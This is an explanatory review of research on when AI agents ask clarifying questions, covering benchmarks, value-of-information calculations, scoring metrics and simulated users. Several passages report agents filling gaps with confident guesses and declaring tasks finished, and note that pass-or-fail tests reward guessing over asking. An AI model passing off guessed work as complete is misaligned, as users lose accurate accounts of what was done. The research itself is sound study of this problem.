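# Testing whether AI agents ask clarifying questions

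## Incomplete requests and the tests that leave them out

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal, a database or a browser. People often give agents incomplete instructions. Suppose someone types "send the report to the team" to an agent that can read their files and use their email. The files include two drafts of the report, and the address book has one list for the sales team and another for the whole project. The agent can ask which draft and which list the person means. It can also look for clues, since one draft might have "final" in its filename and last quarter's report might have gone to the project list. Or it can guess, send the newer draft to the sales list, and report that the task is done.

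The best option depends on the case. If the agent can find the answer in last quarter's email, asking wastes the person's time. If the answer isn't on the computer and the report contains salaries, a wrong guess does harm that nobody can undo. Researchers want to know what agents do when a request is incomplete, and whether they ask when a question is worth the interruption.

Whether an agent asks clarifying questions depends on its harness as well as its model, so a finding that a model rarely asks is about that model in a particular harness. A language model only produces text. The harness, which many papers call a "scaffold", is the software that gives the model context and tools and runs its steps. It passes the request to the model, executes the command that the model writes, and returns the output so that the model can write the next command. The harness makes a large difference to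 what a model can do. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of programming tasks in an early harness and 28.3% in a later one. The harness affects asking even more directly, because if it has no function for reaching the person, the agent can only put a question in its final message, when the run is already over.

### Ambiguity, missing information, and gaps that an agent can fill by looking

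A request is ambiguous if it has several reasonable readings. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024), a collection of unclear queries for testing language models, gives the example "Tell me about the source of Nile", which could mean the river or a board game of that name. A request can also have one obvious reading but lack information needed to answer it well. Another *CLAMBER* example, "Tell me how to reach New York", leaves out where the traveller starts.

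When a request is ambiguous, the agent can ask the user to choose between meanings, such as the river or the game. When information is missing, there is often no short list to choose from. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on detecting ambiguous questions, gives the example "What's the weather like?", where a clarifying question would only be a generic request for more context. The paper leaves such queries out of its scoring of response quality because there is no informative reference answer to compare with. The distinction between the two kinds of request is not sharp. "How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup?" lacks a year, but it can also be described as a choice among tournaments, and Zhang and colleagues count both kinds as ambiguity. In most of this research, an "underspecified" task is one with either problem.

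An agent can sometimes find the missing information itself. The sent-mail folder may show who "the team" is, and a calendar may show where the traveller will be on Friday. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a 2026 audit of a programming benchmark, reviewers went task by task to distinguish ambiguity that a programmer can often resolve by studying nearby code from true underspecification, where the instructions omit a requirement that nobody could reasonably infer. Whether an agent needs to ask a question therefore depends on the information it can access as well as on the wording of the request.

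Searching for an answer can also reveal that a request is incomplete. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael et al., 2020) gives the example of a question about when the first Harry Potter film came out. The question seems to have a single answer, but the Wikipedia article gives November 4, 2001 for the London premiere and November 16 for the release in cinemas. An agent that decides whether to ask only once, at the beginning, will miss cases like this.

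### Why well-known benchmarks supply complete instructions

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Most well-known benchmarks for agents are designed to leave no gaps in their requests, and the history of *SWE-bench* shows why.

*SWE-bench* (2023) consists of 2,294 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a project's code and the text of an issue (a bug report or feature request posted on GitHub) and must edit the code to resolve it. Some hidden tests fail on the original code and must pass after the edit, while others check that the edit has not broken anything else.

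People wrote those issues for other people, who could write back. In one case OpenAI describes, the reporter wrote that a function in the library scikit-learn ignores an option called "copy", and ended by asking whether they had missed something. The hidden test passes only if the function issues a deprecation warning in the exact words that the project's developers chose after some discussion. The agent could not read that discussion or take part in it.

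OpenAI treated underspecified problems in SWE-bench as defects. It had 93 software developers screen 1,699 problems, with three developers rating each, and kept the most severe rating. By that rule, 38.3% of the problems had descriptions that were underspecified and, in the words of the rating criteria, "unfair to be testing on". OpenAI removed these along with problems that had unfair tests, and published 500 of the remainder as SWE-bench Verified. This seems right if the aim is to measure programming skill, because an agent that cannot ask questions should not lose points for failing to guess missing details.

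*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor from the company Scale AI, filled the gaps in tasks instead of discarding them. People wrote a list of requirements for each problem and, where relevant, named the functions and classes that the tests expected. The paper says the benchmark therefore tests whether models can implement a change from detailed instructions, "rather than their ability to resolve ambiguity", and that the version without the added requirements might be interesting too. Despite these additions, the OpenAI audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and underspecified instructions were one of its four main categories of defect.

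Tests of web research follow the same policy. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) has 466 questions for "general AI assistants", such as how many patients enrolled in a certain acne trial between January and May 2018, as listed on the US National Institutes of Health website. Most of the work of writing each question was making sure it had exactly one correct answer. Two new annotators answered each question independently, and 68% of the questions passed this check unchanged; the team corrected or dropped the rest. A question counted as ambiguous if, for example, it relied on a web page that had changed over time without specifying which version to use. BrowseComp, a later benchmark, has 1,266 questions that are difficult to research but have short answers that are easy to verify (*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, 2025).

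Tests leave out incomplete requests for a good practical reason. When a question has one short answer, a program can score the agent's response by comparing strings. Nobody has to judge whether an interpretation was reasonable or answer the agent's questions. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions carry so much detail that they sound unnatural, and that a real user would leave much of it out. They left such incomplete requests for future work.

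Another drawback is that GAIA scores only the final answer, not the steps that led to it. If the acne question left out the dates, several trials might fit. An agent that asked which trial the user meant, got a reply, and answered 90 would get the same full marks as one that picked the right trial by luck. In practice, the agent that asked would do worse, because GAIA's standard prompt requires a final answer in a fixed format and no user is there to reply. Stopping to ask scores zero on that question, while a guess has at least some chance of being right. Guessing is therefore the better strategy whenever an incomplete question gets into a test of this kind.

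Some test tasks still omit details that a solution needs, and a model can sometimes supply them from memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from Django, a web framework, whose hidden tests require a new parameter named "edit_only" that the instructions never explicitly request. GPT-5.2 added it anyway because it recalled from its training data that a parameter of that name had appeared around version 4.1. With a user's private project, the model would have had no release notes to recall.

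### Earlier tests of clarifying questions

Finding out what someone wants before answering is an old professional skill. In what librarians call a reference interview, the librarian works out what a visitor needs, which may differ from what the visitor asked for, before suggesting sources. Good librarians ask open questions, restate the request in other words, and check at the end that the visitor got what they came for.

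A search engine can respond to an ambiguous query with a page of varied results and let the user pick. A conversational system has no such page. *ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) starts from this problem and describes a research competition called ClariQ. Given a request such as "What is Fickle Creek Farm", a system had to rate from 1 to 4 how much the request needed clarification, then choose the most suitable question from a bank. The organisers scored the choice by adding the question and its stored answer to the request and measuring how well a search engine then found the relevant documents.

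In the planned second stage, real people would evaluate the best systems by rating each question for relevance and naturalness. The organisers use a conversation about Zurich zoo to explain why they need both ratings. The system asks whether the user wants the opening hours, and then whether the user wants to know how many elephants there are. The second question is relevant because it matches exactly what the user wants, but the conversation is unnatural because the user has to answer a series of yes-or-no questions to get there.

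AmbigQA, from the same year, avoids asking. Min and colleagues took 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google and found that over half were ambiguous. Their test requires a system to list every plausible answer, each with the question rewritten to fit it. They preferred this to a clarifying question because the user gets a complete reply at once. Listing answers is another alternative to asking, looking and guessing, and it is sensible for facts but works much less well for actions. An agent can give two release dates for a film, but it can't send a confidential report to both teams and let the person pick afterwards.

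CLAMBER extended this testing to large language models, with about 12,000 queries in eight categories. Besides the kinds above, these include queries about invented entities that no model could know and instructions whose examples contradict each other. A model must say whether a query is ambiguous and, if so, write a clarifying question. The test measures how well the model recognizes ambiguity and words its question, and the model has no files or search tool it could use to resolve the ambiguity itself. In *ClarifyMT-Bench*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) class both ClariQ and CLAMBER as single-turn tests. They point out that real conversations continue, and that a user's reply can itself be vague, contradictory or irrelevant.

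### Long tasks and the two modes

In a short exchange, a wrong guess is easy to correct. The user sees an answer about the board game, types "I meant the river", and loses a few seconds. Wrong guesses became more serious when models began to work for hours at a time. If an agent that has to write and send the report picks the wrong quarter's sales figures in the first five minutes, every chart and paragraph it produces after that can be useless, however well made.

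Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, examine incomplete requests in web research, where each finding supplies the terms of the next search. They break a question into checkpoints, and at each one the agent may search, ask or answer. If it settles on the wrong person or edition early on, later searches build on the mistake. The agent can also find that it needs to ask something late in the task, when the person who set it may be unavailable.

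Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) observe in *SWE-INTERACT* that newer coding benchmarks have agents work alone for hours or days, which is only possible if the instructions state every requirement in advance. Developers at work tend instead to send a brief, vague request, look at what the agent has built, and then correct it or add a requirement they hadn't mentioned.

Researchers studying such cases need to distinguish autonomous mode, in which the agent must finish without any reply from a user, from interactive mode, in which a user can reply while the agent works. The user may be a real person, but people are slow and expensive, so most tests use a simulated user, a language model that plays the person who set the task and answers the agent from private notes. The agent usually contacts the simulated user through an ask tool, a function it can call. In SWE-INTERACT, for instance,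 the agent and the simulated user run in separate containers. The notes with the full requirements are in the simulated user's container, where the agent can send messages but cannot open files. The simulated user can inspect the agent's code, as a real developer would.

Whether a benchmark is autonomous or interactive is independent of the kind of task the agent is given. In an assistant-style benchmark, a user brings a request and the agent is scored on whether it fulfills that request. GAIA is assistant-style, and its prompt tells the model it is a general AI assistant, but it runs in autonomous mode. τ-bench is also assistant-style, but it is interactive, with a language model playing a customer who talks to a service agent. Giving the agent a tool for asking questions doesn't by itself make a benchmark a test of asking, because an agent that never calls the tool can still get a perfect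 score if the instructions are already complete.

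## When a question is worth asking, and how asking is scored

Researchers usually use decision theory to judge when an agent should ask a question. In decision theory, the value of information is the improvement a decision-maker can expect from learning something before acting. An agent should ask the user if the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of the interruption, and otherwise carry on. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to papers by Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966.

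### The value of an answer

Take the agent that has a report to send "to the team". Suppose its clues make the project list 70% likely to be the right one and the sales list 30%. Sending the report to the right list is worth 10 to the user, and sending it to the wrong list is worth minus 5. The agent's best guess is the project list, and the expected value of guessing is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5

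If the agent asks first, it gets the list right every time, and the result is 10 minus the penalty for asking. Asking is therefore better when the penalty is below 4.5. If the units are minutes of the user's time, a one-line reply would fall well below that limit, but interrupting a meeting might not.

The value of asking depends on the harm a wrong guess would do as well as on the agent's confidence. At 95% confidence, guessing yields 9.25 and the question is worth 0.75. If the report contains salaries, so that a wrong delivery is worth minus 100, guessing at the same confidence yields 4.5 and the question is worth 5.5. The agent should therefore accept a more disruptive interruption here than it would for the ordinary report at 70% confidence.

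Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, put the rule in a form that an agent can compute. Let V(b) be the expected value of the agent's best action given its current beliefs b. For each answer y that the user might give to a question q, the agent works out its revised beliefs b_y and the value of its best action under those. Then

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) × V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent picks the question for which VoI(q) minus the cost is highest, and asks it if the difference is positive. A language model supplies the probabilities by listing what the user might want and predicting how a user with each intention would reply. The researchers tested this method on choosing flights, shopping online, and a guessing game in which correctly guessing an animal was worth 1 and a medical diagnosis 10. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives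 included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The researchers chose the cost per question themselves, so the experiment shows that an agent can apply the rule once somebody has assigned a value to the user's attention.

An answer has no value if it won't change what the agent does, however unsure the agent was. Suppose the agent also doesn't know whether the user would open the email with "Hi all" or "Dear all", and thinks each equally likely. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, is 1 bit for the greeting and 0.88 bits for the choice of list. An agent that asks whatever reduces its uncertainty most would therefore ask about the greeting first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared methods based on uncertainty alone with a value-of-information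 method on ambiguous factual questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, the uncertainty methods asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions, for about the same correctness.

An agent may need to ask for permission even when the request is clear. For example, it may know exactly which mailing list the user means but still need approval before emailing people outside the company. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) lists authorization as one of three things an answer can change, along with the agent's beliefs and the value of its later actions.

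The calculation also changes if the user can easily correct a mistake. Suppose the report is harmless and the user can have it sent again to the right list, which reduces the payoff from 10 to 8. Guessing then yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, so a question is worth asking only if it reduces the payoff by less than 0.6. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let a simulated user correct wrong answers, their method needed fewer questions and corrections in total than any other method they tried on the same small Llama model. Extra reasoning did not by itself produce good judgment about when to ask. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at any reasoning setting above "low", whether or not it needed the answers.

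### What a pass-or-fail test without a user rewards

Guessing scores higher than asking in any benchmark that grades only the final result and has no user to answer questions, as with an incomplete question in GAIA. In the 70/30 example, an agent that guesses passes 70% of the time, while an agent that asks and gets no answer always fails. Guessing would still score higher if the best guess had a 1% chance of being right. The score also doesn't reflect how much harm a mistake does, since a harmless mistake and a leaked salary list both get zero.

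Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a general version of this. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, abstaining is never the best response, however uncertain the model is about the answer. They count requests for clarification among the responses that earn no credit. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including SWE-bench, score this way. Their formal model leaves out requests whose meaning depends on something only the user knows, such as a question about "phones" from someone thinking of landlines. Applying the result to incomplete requests therefore extends their proof, although the arithmetic is the same.

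Training agents on such tests probably makes them guess more, although this is an inference that these calculations don't measure. In reinforcement learning, developers run the model many times and adjust it to make successful behaviour more likely. A run that ends with an unanswered question never counts as a success. Developers who choose between versions of a model by benchmark score would also favour guessing. The strength of this effect depends on how many incomplete tasks the tests contain and what else goes into training. For example, ratings by people who like being consulted could lead agents to ask more.

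Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, then deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and giving zero for "I don't know". With t at 0.9 the penalty is 9, so a guess with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2, and the model scores better by saying "I don't know". With t at 0.5 the penalty is 1, and the same guess is worth making. This scoring removes the reward for reckless guessing, but testing whether an agent would ask a good question and use the reply requires a user.

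Adding a user creates the opposite problem if questions are not penalized. An agent that asks about everything will get the list right every time, and a pass-or-fail score would give it the same result as one that asked only when it had to.

### What an interruption costs

Researchers disagree about which mistake deserves more attention. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, worry mainly about agents that guess without telling the user. When an agent fills a gap with a confident assumption, the work looks finished and no error message appears, so the user may build on it for days before finding the mistake.

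*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes the drawbacks of asking. It argues that a question breaks the user's concentration and holds up the work until the reply arrives, and that too many questions make people trust the agent less. The paper doesn't measure these effects, but there is older evidence about interruptions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites a 2004 study by Adamczyk and Bailey, which found that how well people do a task depends on when they are interrupted, and 2008 work by Mark and colleagues on how hard it is to recover from a badly timed interruption.

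The two sides accept much the same rule. Elfeki and colleagues say that an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand, and Pu and colleagues want agents to ask when the answer is worth the burden of the question. They disagree about which error is common and serious. The trust argument supports both sides, because a user whose report went to the wrong people will also trust the agent less. The case for asking is strongest when a mistake is hard to spot or impossible to undo, and weakest when the user will see a draft within a minute and can fix it with a sentence. In the original example, someone who rates the burden of a question at 1 should want the agent to ask, and someone who rates it at 6 should want it to guess, so no single rate of asking suits them both.

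The burden of asking also depends on what else the agent and the user have to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one user. Each agent can search for the missing fact, ask for it, or work on parts of the task that don't need it. The model applies separate penalties for delay, each search, notifying the user, and the time the user spends answering.

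Each failed search makes it more likely that the answer isn't there, so the next search is less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the old emails show who "the team" is, and that each search would find the right email half the time if it exists. The first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure the chance falls to 21%, and after two it falls to 14%, so eventually the agent should stop searching and ask.

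Less obviously, an agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking earlier, because the person can reply while it works on something else. When several agents are waiting, the best question to answer first depends on all of them, so no ranking based on each agent separately is optimal. Wang and colleagues tested a policy based on pairs of tasks. Across 864 artificial cases, its costs were on average 18% to 31% lower than those of three standard rules for when to ask. In the model, the agents know the odds of finding each answer and the person always replies correctly, which makes the problem easier than it would be in an office.

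### Which question to ask, and whom

The rule also applies to choosing between questions. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) used it to rank clarifying questions on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The paper's example is a post asking for help with settings on Ubuntu, an operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question. Asking about the wifi card is bad because the answer won't help, and asking whether the user has a specific version on a specific type of processor is bad because the likely reply is just "no".

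Their measure is the expected value of perfect information. For a post p and a question q, it adds up the usefulness U of the post with each possible answer a included, weighted by how likely that answer is:

EVPI(q) = Σ P(a | p, q) × U(p + a)

The formula doesn't subtract the value of the post as it stands, but this doesn't affect the ranking because the amount is the same for every question. The formula also has no penalty for asking, so it can be used to choose the best question on a list but not to decide whether to ask at all. Real answers are seldom perfect, which lowers the value of asking. In the report example, perfect information is worth 4.5. If the user's reply names the right list only nine times in ten, acting on it yields 8.5 on average, and the question is worth 3.

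Judging such rankings is difficult because several questions may be equally good. Rao and Daumé hired ten experts to review 500 posts, with two experts per post, and asked each to choose the best of ten questions. Agreement on the best question was 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.87 when one expert's favourite only had to be acceptable to the other.

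*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) avoids the problem by using puzzles that lack exactly one fact. For example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the puzzle is how many she has now. The equation is y = x₀ − x₁ with x₁ = 1, so the only useful question is how many eggs she started with. A problem is underspecified if its known values and constraints do not determine the target, and *QuestBench* uses problems where learning one more variable would be enough. The model picks a question from a list. The puzzles cover school arithmetic, logic, and planning how to stack blocks, and some of the planning problems need no question.

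On QuestBench, OpenAI's o1-preview chose the right question for 91% of the arithmetic word problems, 50% of the logic problems and 42% of the planning problems. Models that could solve a problem did not always identify what information was missing from it. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved at least one completed version of every logic problem but picked the right question for only 37% of them. The experiments ended in March 2025, so the scores are for older models, but the distinction between solving a problem and noticing what it lacks still matters for interpreting later results. QuestBench measures only part of the skill because it gives the model a list of questions to choose from and doesn't penalize asking.

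An agent with tools must also decide whether to get missing information from the user or from its tools. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of uncertainty about the agent's next action. The method samples several readings of what the user wants and estimates the probability of each possible action under each reading. If the readings lead to different actions, the agent should ask the user. If the action remains uncertain within a single reading, the agent should check the database or the rules. For example, if a customer wants a "later" flight, the agent should ask how much later and check the airline's system to see which flights have seats.

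The researchers classified 19,022 steps from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench and found that 89.1% concerned information the agent could look up, so agents on this benchmark need to look things up far more often than they need to ask. With a small open model, Qwen3-8B, the full method raised success from 17.4% to 28.2%. A version that could only ask reached 25.2%, and one that could only look things up reached 22.9%.

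*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) uses a simpler method. Before each step, the model rates how incomplete the request is and how confident it is in its next action. If the first rating is 0.5 or more, the agent asks a clarifying question. A single confidence score would not distinguish a vague request from a clear but difficult one. Using two ratings slightly lowered average task success across five models and five benchmarks, from 28.6% with a single confidence score to 27.0%.

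### Scores for asking

Researchers use several scores, and each leaves something out. In the table, a blocker is a gap or contradiction that the agent must resolve before it can do the task correctly.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Ask rate | runs with at least one question ÷ all runs |
| Question precision | questions that address a blocker ÷ all questions asked |
| Blocker recall | blockers resolved by asking ÷ all blockers in the task |
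| Ask-F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) |
| Gain per question | (success rate with the ask tool − success rate without it) ÷ number of questions asked |
| pass@k | tasks with at least one success in k runs ÷ all tasks |
| pass^k | tasks with a success in all k runs ÷ all tasks |

**Ask rate** is easy to count but doesn't measure whether the questions were necessary or any good. An agent that opens every task with "Anything else I should know?" has an ask rate of 100%. One remedy is to mix complete and incomplete tasks and treat asking as a yes-or-no prediction that something is missing, so that needless questions count as errors. Matsnev does this with a set of tasks, half of them incomplete, and combines precision and recall over whole runs into an F1 score. An agent that asked on every task would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Matsnev's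 method beat the others in the study on both household and shopping tasks, but its average F1 scores were 0.68 and 0.46, so it scored about the same as always asking on household tasks and worse on shopping tasks.

**Ask-F1**, which comes from Elfeki and colleagues, scores individual questions. Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different blocker. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is

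2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ (0.08 + 0.80) = 14.5%

An ordinary average of precision and recall would be 44%, but Ask-F1 uses the harmonic mean so that a very low value for either one pulls the score down. Because the formula treats precision and recall alike, it can hide an important difference between agents. An agent that asks one good question and ignores the other four blockers has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%. An agent that asks 25 questions and resolves all five blockers has a precision of 20% and a recall of 100%. Both score 33%, although only the second has what it needs to finish the task. Ask-F1 also gives every blocker the same weight, regardless of how much harm a wrong guess would do. It also depends on a complete list of blockers, so a sensible question about something the test's designers overlooked counts as wasted.

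**Gain per question**, from Pu and colleagues, connects asking to results, but it favors agents that rarely ask. For example, an agent that asks 5 questions over 100 tasks and gains 4 percentage points scores 0.8 per question. An agent that asks 60 questions on the same tasks and gains 30 points scores only 0.5, even though its 55 additional questions brought 26 more points. Whether those questions were worth asking depends on how much of a burden each one is, which the score doesn't include. The score is also unreliable when the number of questions is small, because a few lucky runs can produce most of the gain.

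Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. If an agent guesses afresh each time and is right 70% of the time, its pass@3 is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%, and its pass^3 is 0.7³, or 34%. An agent that asks, gets a correct reply and makes no other mistakes scores 100% on both. Asking therefore beats guessing by about 3 points on pass@3 and 66 on pass^3. But an agent that always interprets a given task the same way will pass all three runs or fail all three, so if it is right on 70% of tasks, it scores 70% on both. Neither metric counts questions, so an agent that asks fifty in every run can still score 100%.

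## How a language model plays the user

People who build tests with simulated users have to decide what the user knows, when it speaks, and which questions it won't answer. These decisions affect how willing an agent appears to ask questions. An agent may seem more willing when the user replies to everything the agent writes than when the agent has to call an ask tool to reach the user.

### A customer with private notes

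*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) has a language model play a customer of an online shop or an airline. Before the conversation starts, the model receives private notes on who the customer is and what they want. In one set, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do one of these things, she wants whichever saves the most money. The notes also describe her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

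The customer speaks first, then replies to each of the agent's messages. It can read the conversation but not the agent's database searches, and it ends the conversation with a stop signal. The agent has the company's policy and a set of database tools, but can't see the notes. Afterwards, a program compares the database with the one correct result. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed. In Mei Davis's case, these are two amounts of money.

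The notes limit what the customer can tell the agent, so they have to be complete. If they left out a preferred payment method, the model playing the customer might choose a different one in each run, and an agent that did everything right would sometimes fail. Yao and colleagues ran each of the 115 retail tasks more than 40 times with GPT-4-turbo, looked at the tasks it rarely or never solved, and rewrote any ambiguous notes.

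ThinkingBox, a test system from Microsoft, uses a similar arrangement with stricter rules, which *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gives in full. The customer's opening request is fixed text. GPT-5.4-mini writes each later reply from the private notes, the visible conversation and the agent's latest message. It must copy names, dates and numbers exactly, and answer only what the agent has just asked. If it can't answer any part of the question, it replies "I don't know". If the agent asks the customer to do the agent's work, such as drafting a text, the customer tells the agent to do it. The customer can reply at most ten times. The agent ends the conversation by adding a completion marker to its last message, and its instructions forbid the marker in any message that contains a question.

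These rules are meant to stop the customer from inventing an order number, but they also make some customers unrealistic. In one run, a customer asks about a support ticket, and the agent asks for the email address on the account, which the customer doesn't know. When the agent then asks for a name, a ticket number or an order number, the customer gives an order number from memory, which most real customers would find harder than giving their email address.

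Li and colleagues also checked whether the customer keeps to its notes. Two language models judged 19,390 replies and flagged 6.3% of them for a contradiction or for an unsupported claim that could affect the task. Two people reviewed 60 of the flagged replies, and each agreed with only about half of the flags, so the true rate is probably lower. They also reviewed 60 replies that the models had passed, and agreed with the models on all of them.

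The rate of flagged replies ranged from 0.4% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 23.9% in conversations with GPT-5.2. Nobody checked these per-agent rates by hand, but they suggest that two agents can get answers of different quality from the same simulated customer with the same instructions. In τ-bench's airline tasks, Yao and colleagues attributed at most 4% of the failed runs they examined to the simulated customer. Neither check shows that the customer behaves like a person, which researchers have tested separately.

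### Users who speak only when the agent calls them

In a conversation like these, an agent can learn something without deciding to ask, because the user replies even to a progress report. With an ask tool, the user stays silent until the agent calls the tool with a question, so researchers can see when the agent decides to ask and count the calls.

Pu and colleagues use an ask tool in LHAW, their method for removing details from complete tasks. For example, a payroll task includes the filename april-attendance-data.csv, which the shortened version replaces with "the attendance file". The simulated user, by default GPT-4.1, has the original instructions, the shortened ones, and a list of what is missing. If the agent asks which attendance file to use, the user gives the exact filename. If the agent asks about anything not on that list, the user tells it to use its best judgment.

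For MCP-Atlas, one of the three benchmarks they took tasks from, they changed this last reply to make the conversation more natural, so the user says it isn't sure or can't remember. The change may matter to an agent that takes replies seriously, because "Use your best judgment" gives it permission to choose, whereas after "I can't remember" a wrong choice could still spoil the result.

LHAW also tells its agents that the task may be missing critical information, that an automatic grader will look for exact answers, and that they should use the tool to ask for missing details. Pu and colleagues leave the agent to decide whether a question is necessary. But people seldom say that their request may be incomplete, so agents may well ask more often in these experiments than in ordinary use.

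*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the test by Elfeki and colleagues that introduced the Ask-F1 score, has a stricter tool. Trained annotators remove or obscure three to five pieces of critical information in each task and store them in a list of blockers. The tool releases a stored answer only if the agent's question directly targets a blocker on the list, so a general question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" should yield no information.

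The designs differ most when an agent asks about several things at once. Suppose an agent told to send "the report to the team" asks which team the user means and whether to attach the appendix. The user's notes identify the team but don't mention an appendix. ThinkingBox's customer would name the team and then, under its rule for partial answers, ask the agent about the appendix. LHAW's user would name the team and leave the appendix to the agent's judgment. HiL-Bench's gatekeeper could release the team's name but would have nothing to release about the appendix.

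A strict gatekeeper makes questions easy to score because each one either matches a blocker or doesn't, so researchers can calculate precision and recall directly. To do the same for ThinkingBox, somebody would have to read each conversation, pick out the questions, and decide which ones the task required. But the user the gatekeeper plays has no preferences beyond the list of blockers, while a real person might well have one about the appendix.

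### A hotel booking from request to database check

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* explains the system using a task about a hotel room, and Li and colleagues reproduce GPT-5.4's successful run of the same task.

The customer asks for a quiet room for an upcoming booking but doesn't identify the booking. At the start of every run, ThinkingBox creates a fresh copy of the hotel company's records, with no special requests on the booking and an open support ticket about a quiet room. The customer's private notes contain the booking reference and a preference for a room away from elevators and ice machines.

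GPT-5.4 first searched the company's policies and found that quiet rooms are free but not guaranteed. It explained this to the customer and asked for the booking reference and email address. Once it had both, it looked up the booking, the customer's profile and the support tickets. It then added "quiet room" to the booking and marked the open ticket as solved, with a note on what it had done.

After each run, a program compares all the records with the expected ones. An agent fails if it makes a wrong change, misses a required one or makes an extra one, such as opening a second ticket for the same request. It can search in any order. The agent must also tell the customer that the room is subject to availability. The database doesn't record this statement, so a language model checks the final message for it.

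GPT-5.4 never asked what kind of quiet room the customer wanted. The profile described a light sleeper who prefers rooms away from elevators, but GPT-5.4 wrote only "quiet room" on the booking, and the run passed. Microsoft's expected result is different. It requires the booking to read "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines", so GPT-5.4's run would fail. Only the customer's notes mention the ice machines, so the agent would have had to ask about the room as well as the booking reference. One line in the expected records therefore determines whether the task tests anything more than collecting the details needed to find a booking.

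### ThinkingBox's results

The full benchmark, ThinkingBox-Bench, has 507 tasks set in five fictional organizations: a retailer, a hotel group, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk, and a consulting firm's IT and HR desk. Microsoft reports results for 12 models, each of which attempted every task 20 times. GPT-5.4 did best, passing 65.36% of its runs. Li and colleagues report newer results for 18 models, led by Claude Opus 5 with 66.50%. The difference between these two scores is well within the margin of error. The table shows five of the 18 models.

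| Model | Runs passed | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 54 |

Agents with similar average scores can differ greatly in consistency. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 each passed about 58% of their runs, but Astra passed 231 tasks every time and Kimi-K3 only 68. An agent would have a record like Kimi-K3's if it guessed afresh in each run, or if it asked whenever it should but sometimes misused a tool. The customer's wording also changes from run to run, which may add to the variation. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

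Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs by what went wrong. On average, they attributed 79.9% of a model's failures to tool use, compared with 77.5% in Microsoft's account. In these runs, a tool returned an error or a search found nothing, and the agent didn't recover. Another 10.3% of failures involved a wrong change to the records, 7.0% an incomplete response to the customer, and 2.9% no attempt at the required change.

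Tool use accounts for a large share of the failures partly because of how the program sorts them. Each failed run gets one label, and the program checks for unrecovered tool errors first. If an agent invents a booking reference, gets an error and gives up, the run counts as a tool failure, even though the agent should have asked the customer. There is no label for failing to ask. The closest label, for incomplete responses, includes missing confirmations, but it also covers contradictory or unfinished messages, and the program applies it only when no earlier label fits.

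Agents seldom stopped to ask a question at the point of failure. Li and colleagues analyzed 79,853 failed runs by 12 models and found that 85% ended with the completion marker and a message containing no question, which means the agents had treated the work as finished. Asking the customer another question wouldn't always have helped, though. In the run where the customer didn't know their own email address, the agent eventually found the ticket and reported its status, and the customer replied that this solved the problem. The run failed because company policy, which the agent had but the customer knew nothing about, required the agent to put the ticket on hold.

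### What these scores show about willingness to ask

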